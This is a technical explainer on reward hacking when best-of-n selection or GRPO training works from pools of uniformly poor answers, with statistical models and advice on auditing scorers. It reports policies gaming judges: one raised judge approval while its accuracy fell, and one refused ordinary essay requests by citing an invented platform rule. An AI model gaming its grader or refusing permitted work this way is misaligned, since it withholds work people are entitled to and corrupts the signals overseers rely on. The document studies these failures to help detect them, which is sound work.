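# Reward model exploitation when every candidate answer is poor, and how the starting model shapes the shortcuts that training finds

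## Scorers, candidate pools and policies

Reward model exploitation occurs when a language model, or a procedure that picks among its answers, earns higher grades from an automatic grader without giving better answers. In the later stages of building a model, developers sample several answers to a prompt, grade them, and then either show the user the top-graded answer or train the model to write more answers like it. Both practices work as long as the grades track quality. They are least reliable when every sampled answer is bad, because the answers then differ little in quality, and length, layout or a confident tone can determine which one gets the top grade. A model trained on such comparisons mostly picks up habits it already showed occasionally, so two models trained with the same grader may go wrong in different ways.

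A program can grade some tasks, for example by running a unit test on code or comparing a final number with the known result. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts the question of who is president of the United States with the question of which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. No program can settle the second question, and the same is true of judging essays, advice and most conversation. People could grade these, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe. So developers use a scorer, an automatic stand-in for the verdict they want. True quality is how good an answer is by the standard that the scorer stands in for, such as whether the total of a sum is right, or roughly what a careful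 reader would think of an essay.

### Reward models and judges

There are two common kinds of scorer. A reward model is a language model that developers have converted into a grader, usually by adding a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the preferred one. In the standard version, which Lambert derives from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, scores r₁ and r₂ for two answers give the predicted probability that the first one wins:

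P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Reward model training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the first answer the same 73% chance of being preferred as scores of −3 and −4. The objective sets no score at which an answer counts as good enough, so the highest-scoring answer in a pool may still be poor.

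A judge is a language model that receives grading instructions in its prompt. It can grade one answer at a time (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise). *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used pointwise judges that gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) asked the judge only whether the final answer was correct, and based the reward on how strongly the judge's output favoured "Yes" over "No".

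An off-the-shelf judge needs no preference data, and a developer can change its criteria by editing the prompt. But a reward model with enough training data from the same domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run, according to *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used both kinds of scorer to predict which of two websites people would prefer. Lambert likewise finds that judges tend to do worse than reward models on the usual tests of scorers. The two categories overlap, though, since Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on a larger model's verdicts.

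The choice between pointwise and pairwise grading matters when a pool is bad. A pointwise judge can give every answer a 2 out of 10, which signals the problem but doesn't identify a best answer. Its scale is also coarser than it looks. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that a GPT-5 judge with a 0-to-100 scale used only about 20 distinct values. Liu and colleagues got finer scores by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, which breaks ties but cannot guarantee that the extra decimals measure quality. A pairwise judge nearly always names a winner, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses pairwise grading for tasks that nobody can verify, on the ground that such tasks benefit from relative judgments. But a pairwise judge can prefer one useless answer to another, and the preference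 alone doesn't show that both are useless.

### Picking one answer: best-of-n

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n. The system samples n answers to one prompt independently from the model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The n answers form the candidate pool. Best-of-n does not change the model, as Lambert stresses. The "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a single query, often rely on related techniques.

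Landesberg gives a small example of what best-of-n can gain. Four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect scorer returns the 0.90 answer. If a judge gives all four the same top mark, the system has to pick at random, for an expected quality of about 0.74. The perfect scorer's gain of 0.16 exists only because one candidate stands out. Without that candidate, the other three are within 0.02 of each other and even a perfect scorer adds almost nothing, though an imperfect scorer will still pick a winner if its scores differ.

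Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring answer in a pool tends to be one that the scorer overrates, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such an answer.

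### Changing the model: group-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the model that wrote the answers, which is called the policy. Many training runs now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor needed a second network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate the policy's expected score on each prompt. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

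In one training step, using the numbers from Wang's experiments, the policy receives 8 maths problems and writes 8 answers to each. The judge scores all 64. For each answer, the algorithm subtracts the mean score of the 8 answers to the same problem and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's group-relative advantage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same formula. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, applying the same advantage to every word of an answer. The updated policy writes new answers in the next step. Wang ran 150 to 250 steps; Liu and colleagues, also with 8 answers per prompt, ran up to 1,200.

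Subtracting the mean removes all information about the general level of a group's scores. If four answers score 0.30, 0.34, 0.28 and 0.48, their mean is 0.35, so the last answer is 0.13 above it and training reinforces that answer. Scores of 0.80, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.98 would produce the same update. Even if all four answers in the low-scoring group are wrong, training still reinforces one of them. A program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would score all four at zero, so every advantage would be zero and the group's scores would not move the policy. A scorer with graded marks almost always scores some answers higher than others, so the policy still moves.

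### Shortcuts and where they come from

A surface feature is a property of an answer that can move its score without changing its true quality. Length is the standard example. In their survey, Wang and colleagues add formatting and an authoritative tone, which people tended to approve of when they labelled the training pairs. A shortcut is a kind of output that earns reward through a surface feature or a loophole instead of through the task. Shortcuts are sometimes hard to spot. In one of Wang's runs, the policy had to add up the pictures that three children drew. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, accepted the answer because everything except the last sum looked like a correct solution.

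Other shortcuts are blatant. Liu and colleagues trained a policy against a judge model that reasons before scoring. After about 1,100 steps, the policy was refusing ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited an invented platform rule that forbade them and added a note praising the refusal. These outputs also scored highly with the much larger model used as the study's gold standard. A "true quality" figure from another model is itself a scorer's output and can be wrong in the same way.

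Reward hacking is training or selection that raises the score through shortcuts while true quality stays flat or falls. Khalaf and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires quality to fall once optimization passes a threshold while the score keeps rising. The wider definition fits Wang's results better, since accuracy barely changed in several of those runs. In one run that meets both definitions, the share of a small policy's answers that a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 steps, while accuracy on 200 unseen problems fell from 0.33 to 0.25. A control run with the same recipe, but with reward only for correct answers, ended at 0.32, so the judge's reward probably caused the fall.

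The shortcut that training finds depends partly on the policy prior, which is the probability the starting model gives each kind of output before reinforcement learning begins. If the model uses bullet points in one answer out of five, a group of eight sampled answers will usually contain one or two with bullets, and a scorer that gives bullets higher scores can reward them from the first step. Training will probably never sample a bulleted answer to reinforce if the model writes only one in a million. Lambert makes the general point that reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own outputs, so updates stay close to what the model already does.

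Developers often use a KL penalty to keep the policy near that starting point. The penalty is a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. For example, a policy that begins to fill its answers with emoji loses reward if the starting model rarely used them. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard of its type, present in most implementations as of 2026. However, Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent reward hacking by policies trained with judges that score answers without reasoning first, and they left it out of their main runs. Wang also trained without it.

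### Three kinds of poor pool

"All the candidates are poor" can describe three different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The pool may contain no correct answer. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* that no selection rule can recover an answer the model never generated. In such cases, a better scorer helps best-of-n only by showing that the system should return nothing or sample again. In training, the answer the scorer ranks first is wrong, and the update makes wrong answers of that type more common.

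Correct answers may instead be present but rare, and the system fails when it doesn't select one. *TRUER* (2026) measures this loss for majority voting over pools of 32 by comparing how often a pool contains a correct answer with how often the system returns one. Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison on 2,450 medical questions, using several systems in which copies of a model answered separately and then voted or discussed. A perfect selector would have beaten these systems by 13 to 14 percentage points. When the most common answer was wrong but a correct one was available, a committee of models that reviewed each other's work still reported that wrong answer 73% of the time.

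Using a judge does not automatically fix this problem. Where correct answers were scarcest, the judge in the same study ranked a correct answer above a wrong one less than half the time. Scarcity within the pool does not fully explain this, because when Ji and colleagues built pools with exactly two correct and six wrong answers, the judge still did worse on questions that the model seldom got right. The model's errors on those questions seem to look as convincing as its correct solutions. This matters in training because a lone correct answer is among the most useful things a group can contain, and if the scorer gives it a score below the group's mean, the update makes such answers even rarer.

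In the third situation, quality comes in degrees and every answer is poor, as with eight dull poems or eight thin summaries of a report. The best answer is only slightly better than the rest. Landesberg's data, from 5,000 prompts with four main candidates each, suggest that answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and differences among answers to the same prompt for only 19%. A single bad pick then does little harm, since even a random choice would be almost as good as the best. But if the longest of eight dull poems wins on one prompt after another, training will consistently push the model to write longer poems and do little to make them better.

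In a uniformly poor pool, no answer is good and true quality usually varies little. The term covers pools with no correct answer and pools where every answer is low in quality. It excludes pools with a rare correct answer, though these can look the same to someone who sees only the scores.

This raises two questions for anyone who runs or audits such a system: what does the scorer reward when there is little quality to reward, and which shortcut will a policy learn from those rewards, given its starting model? Liu and colleagues came across the second question almost incidentally when they trained three different starting models against the same reasoning judges. Only the policy that began as Llama-3.1-8B earned top scores on an outside benchmark by refusing and inventing a rule. The other two scored lower, which Liu and colleagues suggest is due to the difference in starting model.

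## Why selection among poor answers favours surface features

Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest total score, so the winner depends mostly on whichever part of the score varies more within the pool, quality or surface features. A simple statistical model shows how strongly surface features determine the winner when quality varies little.

### A score in two parts

For the answers to one prompt, suppose that

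score = true quality + surface effect

where the surface effect is whatever length, layout, tone and the scorer's other mistakes add to the score or take away from it. Suppose also that the two parts are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with standard deviation a for quality and b for the surface effect. The score then has standard deviation √(a² + b²).

Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest of n scores. Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal, which is about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. m grows slowly with n, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives √(2 log n) as an upper limit. On average, the winning score is m·√(a² + b²) above the mean score.

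Only part of that lead is quality. If an answer scores d points above the mean, its expected quality is d·a²/(a² + b²) above the mean, and the surface effect accounts for the other d·b²/(a² + b²). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how quality changes under increasing optimization against a reward model, derives the same formula. Its interpretation is that optimization divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Putting the winner's lead in place of d gives the expected gains over a random pick:

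rise in quality = m·a² / √(a² + b²)

rise in surface effect = m·b² / √(a² + b²)

Best-of-n raises surface effects b²/a² times as much as it raises quality, where b is the spread of surface effects and a is the spread of quality. If surface effects vary twice as much as quality, they therefore rise four times as much. This ratio does not depend on the pool size n, so sampling fewer answers shrinks both gains in the same proportion.

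### The same scorer on two pools

Suppose n = 16 and a scorer has b = 0.5. Suppose also that a = 1 in a mixed pool, which contains good and bad answers, and a = 0.1 in a uniformly poor pool.

| | Mixed pool | Poor pool |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of quality (a) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Spread of surface effect (b) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of score variance due to quality | 80% | 4% |
| Rise in quality | 1.58 | 0.03 |
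| Rise in surface effect | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Rise in quality with a perfect scorer | 1.77 | 0.18 |

The scorer is equally noisy in both columns, but best-of-16 yields almost no quality gain in the poor pool and more than twice the surface effect seen in the mixed pool. In the mixed pool, a long and empty answer usually loses to a good one. The poor pool has no good answers, so the winner's surface effect is close to the 0.88 that selection on surface features alone would produce. Going from 16 to 64 samples in the poor pool raises the surface effect by another 0.28 but quality by only 0.01.

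The scorer's apparent accuracy also depends on which pools of answers are used to measure it. Under the model's assumptions, the scorer ranks a random pair of answers correctly 85% of the time in the mixed pool and 56% of the time in the poor one. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the ratio of signal to noise on each prompt determines a reward model's accuracy.

Normal distributions are a convenience, but they seem to fit real reward models reasonably well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained small reward models on its preferences. A formula for choosing among independent normal draws using limited comparisons explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains from optimization.

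### Low spread and low level

The formulas don't include average quality. With a = 0.1, sixteen excellent answers would give the same split between quality and surface effect as sixteen terrible ones. Similarly, Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a scorer that is wrong by the same constant on every answer still ranks the answers perfectly. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gain from optimization that grows with the spread of true quality and doesn't depend on its mean.

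Pools of poor answers are prone to the problem because their quality often varies little. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the policy is correct with probability p. The standard deviation of quality is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when the policy gets half its answers right and about 0.1 when it gets one in a hundred right. Marks out of ten behave similarly when most answers are near the bottom of the scale. However, a pool that ranges from useless to mediocre can have a low average and still contain real differences in quality for a scorer to detect.

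Poor answers create a second problem if the scorer is less accurate on them, as Ji and colleagues' results on medical questions suggest. In the two-part model, lower accuracy means a larger b. Doubling b to 1 in the poor pool halves the rise in quality to about 0.02 and doubles the rise in surface effect to about 1.76.

### When errors depend on quality

With independent normal parts, best-of-n never does worse on average than a random pick. That guarantee can fail if surface effects and quality are correlated. Writing c for their covariance, the rise in quality becomes

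m·(a² + c) / √(a² + b² + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the matching result for selection above a high threshold. If quality varies more than the error does, selection raises quality whatever the correlation between them. That assumption fails in a poor pool. The formula turns negative when the correlation falls below −a/b, which is −0.2 in the poor pool above. In the mixed pool, no correlation can be that low. At a correlation of −0.5, best-of-16 lowers quality by 0.06 in the poor pool but raises it by 1.53 in the mixed pool. Such a correlation could arise if a model pads its answers most when it has least to say. A positive correlation helps only modestly, with quality in the poor pool rising by 0.11 at +0.5.

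Errors can also be larger at some levels of quality than at others, even if they average zero at every level. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if errors are normally distributed with a spread that depends on quality, best-of-n converges, as n grows, on the quality level where the spread is widest. Only an answer with a large error can reach the top of a large pool, and large errors are most common at that level. If the spread is widest among the worst answers, selection ends up doing worse than a random pick. This happened in some of their simulations, and in one setting where performance declined, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

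In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a small example of the same problem, in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. Scores are exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for the rest the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for ever higher scores then brings expected quality back to the average, because extreme scores come almost entirely from answers near the mean with large errors.

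### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a heavy-tailed one. Kwa and colleagues compare light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no ceiling, expected quality rises without limit as the required score rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has much lighter tails, expected quality falls back to its average, the same as without selection, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error unrelated to the answer's quality.

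*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed type. Selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than b/a can be counterproductive. On the figures above, this rule would allow selecting the top half of the mixed pool but would rule out any selection in the poor pool, where b/a is 5. The paper also describes a worst case in which the lowest-quality options have the thickest error tails, and stricter selection makes the outcome worse without limit.

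Gui and colleagues simulated pools of up to 512 answers whose quality lay within fixed limits. When the scorer's errors were normally distributed, the selected answer's quality kept improving as the pool grew. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levelled off. With the heaviest tails they tried, it rose, peaked and then declined. A closer correlation between score and quality delayed the peak and softened the decline, so quality would probably start to fall at a smaller pool size when the answers are poor and the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. The fall would be small, because a poor pool offers little quality to gain. In a mixed pool, heavy tails could erase most of a gain of 1.58.

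Evidence that real scorers behave this way is thin. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that one 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 model-written texts and found them approximately normal. This does not prove that the errors are harmless, because the shape of the distribution does not show which answers score highly. Gui and colleagues checked which answers did, using 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the share of correct answers in the top-scoring eighth was at least as high as in the whole pool. The six exceptions all involved Python programming tasks. On these, picking the program that a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored highest out of 32 gave a correct result about 8 percentage points less often than picking at random. The study does not establish why, so heavy tails are only one possible explanation.

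### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

Goodhart's law is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. In the extremal kind, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The causal kind occurs when someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected to it, and so changes that relationship. The adversarial kind requires another agent with different goals.

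The two-part model is a case of regressional Goodhart. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" gives the example of a measure equal to the goal plus normal noise, and describes the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. A poor pool is an unusually severe case, since noise accounts for 96% of the score variance. The effect also doesn't require the heavy optimization often associated with Goodhart's law, because the split between quality and surface effect is just as lopsided when the system chooses between two answers as among a thousand.

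The other kinds help explain why a scorer responds to surface features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses length as an example of both the extremal and the causal kind. In the extremal case, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selection then favours answers far longer than any for which this was true. In the causal case, length and quality share a cause, such as how much the writer knows, so picking the longest answer gives more words without more knowledge. Something close to the extremal kind can occur in a poor pool even before selection, because a hard prompt can elicit answers unlike those in the scorer's training data, and a rule that worked for competent answers may not work for them.

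*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also notes that if regressional effects were the only ones, quality would always rise with the score under these assumptions. In the paper's experiments, quality eventually fell, which it attributes mainly to extremal effects. The two-part model thus describes a mild case, in which effort spent on selection is wasted but answers do not get worse.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, using Bayes' rule. In the poor pool, that means multiplying each answer's lead over the mean score by 0.04. The winner's average lead of 0.90 then shrinks to 0.03, a realistic estimate of the quality advantage that selection achieved. But the correction shrinks every lead by the same factor, so the same answer still wins. It also requires knowing a and b for each prompt, and a system with access only to scores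 cannot separate them.

### Does a bad choice among bad answers cost anything?

One objection is that choosing badly among equally bad answers loses almost nothing. The worked example supports this. Compared with a perfect scorer, the imperfect one lowers the quality of the chosen answer by about 0.14 points in the poor pool, where it is nearly useless, and by about 0.19 in the mixed pool. The objection is right if a user receives one answer and knows that it may be bad.

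Selection among poor answers fails when the system presents the winner as good. A random answer from the poor pool has typical surface features. Best-of-16 returns an answer of nearly the same quality whose surface effect is 0.87 higher, or about 1.7 standard deviations. If people respond to the same features as the scorer, the selected answer is harder to recognise as bad. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studied models that control robots, found that selection from larger candidate pools increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores.

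A high raw score doesn't show that the winning answer is good. *Poolwise* (2026) split 356 prompts by length into two halves and compared the average scores that 17 reward models gave to the responses in each half. All 17 gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of helpfulness showed no clear difference. Part of a score therefore depends on the prompt, so a fixed pass mark can accept a bad answer to one prompt and reject a better answer to another.

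The objection also assumes that the answers are equally bad. Suppose that 15 of the 16 answers come from the poor pool and one is a point better than their average. With b = 0.5, the good answer has the highest score only about 58% of the time. The other 42% of the time, the system picks an answer that is roughly one point worse. Missing the best answer is common even in small pools. The strongest reward model in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied user preferences, identified the best of four answers about 49% of the time.

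Small errors can add up during training. In the example, scores have a standard deviation of 1.12 in the mixed pool and 0.51 in the poor one. Group-relative advantages are divided by the pool's standard deviation, so they have a standard deviation of 1 in both pools, and the poor pool gets as much weight in training as the mixed one. On average, one unit of advantage corresponds to 0.89 points of quality and 0.22 of surface effect in the mixed pool, but only 0.02 points of quality and 0.49 of surface effect in the poor pool.

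*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that when rewards vary little, the expected training signal almost vanishes, so noise may dominate estimates based on samples, and rescaling the rewards magnifies that noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes a similar problem with image generators. Two popular image scorers give nearly identical scores to different images made from the same prompt. Dividing by that tiny spread makes training optimize for meaningless differences, and the scores rise while the pictures get worse.

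Whether these errors accumulate depends on how consistent they are. If the surface effect were independent random noise for each answer, the updates it causes would largely cancel out over thousands of prompts. This may be why some training runs tolerate noisy rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached peak scores close to those of noise-free runs with a 5% noise rate. A consistent preference, such as one for longer poems, does not cancel out. If the surface effect in the worked example is consistent in this way, training can repeat the 0.87 push thousands of times.

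Even so, not every scoring error harms training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model of training and find that an error usually matters little if the answer still scores below the policy's average, or if the policy almost never produces such answers. Neither condition holds for the highest-scoring answer in a poor pool, because it scores above the group's average and the policy produces answers like it often enough for one to appear among 16 samples. Shang and colleagues also show that an error can help when it lowers the score of a mediocre answer on which the policy would otherwise get stuck. But the policy then needs a better answer to move towards, and a uniformly poor pool doesn't contain one.

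## Testing whether a scorer can rank a given pool

A scorer's accuracy on a public benchmark poorly predicts how well it will choose among a particular policy's answers. In the two-part model above, the same scorer ranks 85% of pairs correctly in a mixed pool and 56% in a poor one. Anyone who plans to use a scorer for best-of-n or training should first audit it by sampling pools from the system it will be used with, labelling a subset, and computing a few statistics that compare answers to the same prompt.

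### Sampling and labelling

The prompts should come from the system's real traffic or training set, and the answers should be sampled from the policy itself, at the temperature and pool size the system will use. Easier prompts or answers make the scorer look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each pool, the correlation between a judge's scores and the reference labels rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other answers apart.

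A program or an answer key can label answers to checkable tasks, but essays and advice need careful human readers. Every answer in a chosen pool needs a label, because the statistics compare answers within a pool. Choosing prompts at random is safest. When Landesberg concentrated the labels on prompts where the judge's top two scores were close, the estimates were noisier than with a random subset. The 95% confidence interval for recovery (defined below) was 18.8% to 23.2% with labels for all 5,000 prompts, and 17.3% to 29.1% with labels for a tenth of them. About 500 labelled prompts are therefore enough to show that a judge is weak, but not to distinguish between two judges of similar strength.

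Questions that the policy rarely answers correctly need more samples. A policy that gets a question right 2% of the time has a 72% chance of producing no correct answer in 16 attempts, but only an 8% chance in 128. Ji and colleagues started with 16 attempts per question and made up to 128 if none was correct.

### What to compute

A prompt's share of correct answers is the number of correct answers divided by the number sampled. The auditor should also count the pools with no correct answer.

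Rank AUC is the chance that the scorer places a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one from the same pool. Suppose a pool of eight contains two correct answers, and the scorer ranks them second and fifth. Each can be paired with six wrong answers, which makes 12 pairs. The second-place answer beats five wrong ones and the fifth-place answer beats three, so the rank AUC is 8/12, or 0.67. A random order averages 0.5. Best-of-n would still return a wrong answer from this pool, because the scorer ranks one first. The calculation excludes pools that are entirely right or entirely wrong, because they contain no pairs of correct and wrong answers.

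Within-prompt correlation is a similar test for when quality comes in degrees. For each answer, the auditor subtracts the pool's mean score from the answer's score and the pool's mean quality from its quality, then correlates the two sets of differences across all pools. The subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers all the answers to a prompt together.

The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a pool in which both answers get the same score. A high tie rate leaves much of the choice to chance.

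Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the scorer achieves:

recovery = (Q_scorer − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

The three Qs are the true quality, averaged over all prompts, of the answer the scorer picks, a random answer, and the best answer in the pool. Recovery is 100% for a perfect scorer, 0% for one that matches random choice, and negative for one that tends to pick worse-than-average answers.

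Landesberg shows that recovery equals ρ, the within-prompt correlation between score and quality, if both are normally distributed and no scores tie. When both are standardized, an answer with score s has expected quality ρs, so the top-scoring answer's expected quality is ρ times the expected top score. Standardized scores and quality follow the same distribution, so the expected top score equals the expected top quality. Recovery is the top-scoring answer's expected quality divided by the expected top quality, which is therefore ρ. For the scorer in the two-part model, this gives a recovery of 89% in the mixed pool and 20% in the poor one.

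An audit should also report the denominator of this ratio. In a uniformly poor pool, the best answer is barely better than a random one, so even high recovery adds little quality, and the recovery estimate becomes unstable.

### When correct answers are rare

Ji and colleagues measured rank AUC on 15,336 questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), MedXpertQA (medicine) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about short stories). DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the answers, each with a supporting rationale. In a separate call, the same model ranked anonymous rationales in pools of eight, without being told which option each answer had selected. The 67,163 pools yielded 823,988 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

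Rank AUC was below 0.5 where correct answers were rarest, and it rose steeply as their share increased. Ji and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, and the curve reached half of its rise above chance when 14.7% of answers were correct.

That figure is not a pass mark, because the fitting procedure fixed the bottom of the curve at 0.5. The curve cannot represent the below-chance results. MMLU-Pro also supplied 78% of the pairs, and on GPQA alone the halfway point was 29.8%.

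The control described earlier, with exactly two correct and six wrong answers in every pool, gave a similar curve, with a halfway point of 12.2% over 12,184 questions. The judge therefore does not do better simply because it sees more correct answers in a pool. The relation also held when a different model, Mimo v2.5, ranked DeepSeek's answers, so it is probably not caused by a model judging its own answers.

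The halfway points were higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, at 28.6% for 475 multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for 811 questions with open answers. If a policy gets a fifth of its answers right, a scorer may therefore rank them less reliably on one benchmark than on another.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 15 other models, each asked to accept or reject single solutions. The judges accepted correct solutions less often as problems got harder, but their success at rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend. The paper suggests that judges reject correct solutions because they tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's, and on hard problems their own answer is often wrong. In the hard set, the judge had made a solving mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected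 a correct solution. A more capable judge helped little on hard problems.

### A poor ranking can still beat a vote

Ji and colleagues then compared rules for selecting one answer from a stored pool of eight. They used 81,390 pools drawn from 16,278 questions, which now included the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. A random answer was correct 42.53% of the time, and the most common answer 63.82%. The judge's first choice was correct 69.04% of the time, and combining votes with the judge's ranking raised accuracy to between 70.82% and 70.95%.

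One version of the combined rule gives the candidates weights of 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1 in the order the judge ranks them, then returns the answer with the largest total. A correct answer that appears only once can therefore beat a wrong answer that appears more often, but not always. If the correct answer is ranked first, its weight of 64 beats a wrong answer ranked fourth and sixth, which totals 34, but loses to one ranked second, third and fifth, which totals 101.

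The judge's first choice beat the vote by 6.02 points even on questions where fewer than 12.5% of answers were correct. This seems to conflict with the rank AUC below 0.5 at the bottom of the range, partly because this group also includes questions with somewhat higher shares of correct answers. The vote is also a weak baseline here, because an option that appears once in eight answers almost never wins a vote, while a random pick finds it one time in eight. An auditor should therefore compare the scorer with random choice as well as with voting. Where more than 62.5% of answers were correct, the judge's first choice did 3.22 points worse than the vote.

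### A policy that broke the pattern

The share of correct answers does not always predict how well a judge ranks. Ji and colleagues had Mimo v2.5 answer 12,477 of the same questions twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. DeepSeek judged both sets of answers, with an average rank AUC of 0.8493 each time. A curve fitted to the share of correct answers explained 93% of the variation in rank AUC with reasoning on, but 2% with it off. With reasoning off, the judge ranked about as well where correct answers were scarce as where they were common.

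Zhou and colleagues' results probably explain this. Weak models make mistakes that are easier to spot, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models make an early error and then reason coherently from it. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. A policy that often fails through careless mistakes can give few correct answers even on questions that are easy for the judge.

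The prompts may have contributed too. Ji and colleagues asked the policy to consider a different option on each attempt, though it was free to choose another. A model that answers without reasoning may have followed the suggestion more often, which would spread its answers across more options and leave many of them weakly argued. In pools of 16 answers from Mimo without reasoning, the vote was right 20.28% of the time and DeepSeek's first choice was right 57.73% of the time.

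The exception did not extend to GPQA, where the same policy without reasoning showed the usual relation, with a halfway point of 20.7%. The flat result came mainly from the much larger MMLU-Pro. A low share of correct answers is therefore a reason to test the scorer on those questions, but it cannot replace the test.

### Lucky guesses and wrong answer keys

A rank AUC below 0.5 does not prove that the judge is at fault. On a multiple-choice question, a policy can pick the right option by luck and defend it badly, and a judge that ranks rationales would be correct to place that answer low. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so blind guessing is right about 10% of the time, not far below the 14.7% halfway point. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that matching the answer key does not show that the rationale is sound.

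Another of their experiments fits this reading but does not settle it. They took 713 pools in which correct answers were outnumbered and moved rationales between answers. Rank AUC fell from 0.684 with the original pairings to 0.482, so the judge was using the fit between rationale and conclusion. But they found no clear benefit from keeping rationales with their own answers for the questions with the lowest shares of correct answers. Either those rationales contained no useful information or the judge could not recognise it.

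Lucky guesses cannot be the whole explanation. They are much less likely on open questions, yet the open questions in Humanity's Last Exam had a higher halfway point than the multiple-choice ones. The solving mistakes that Zhou and colleagues found also show that judges do reject correct work for bad reasons.

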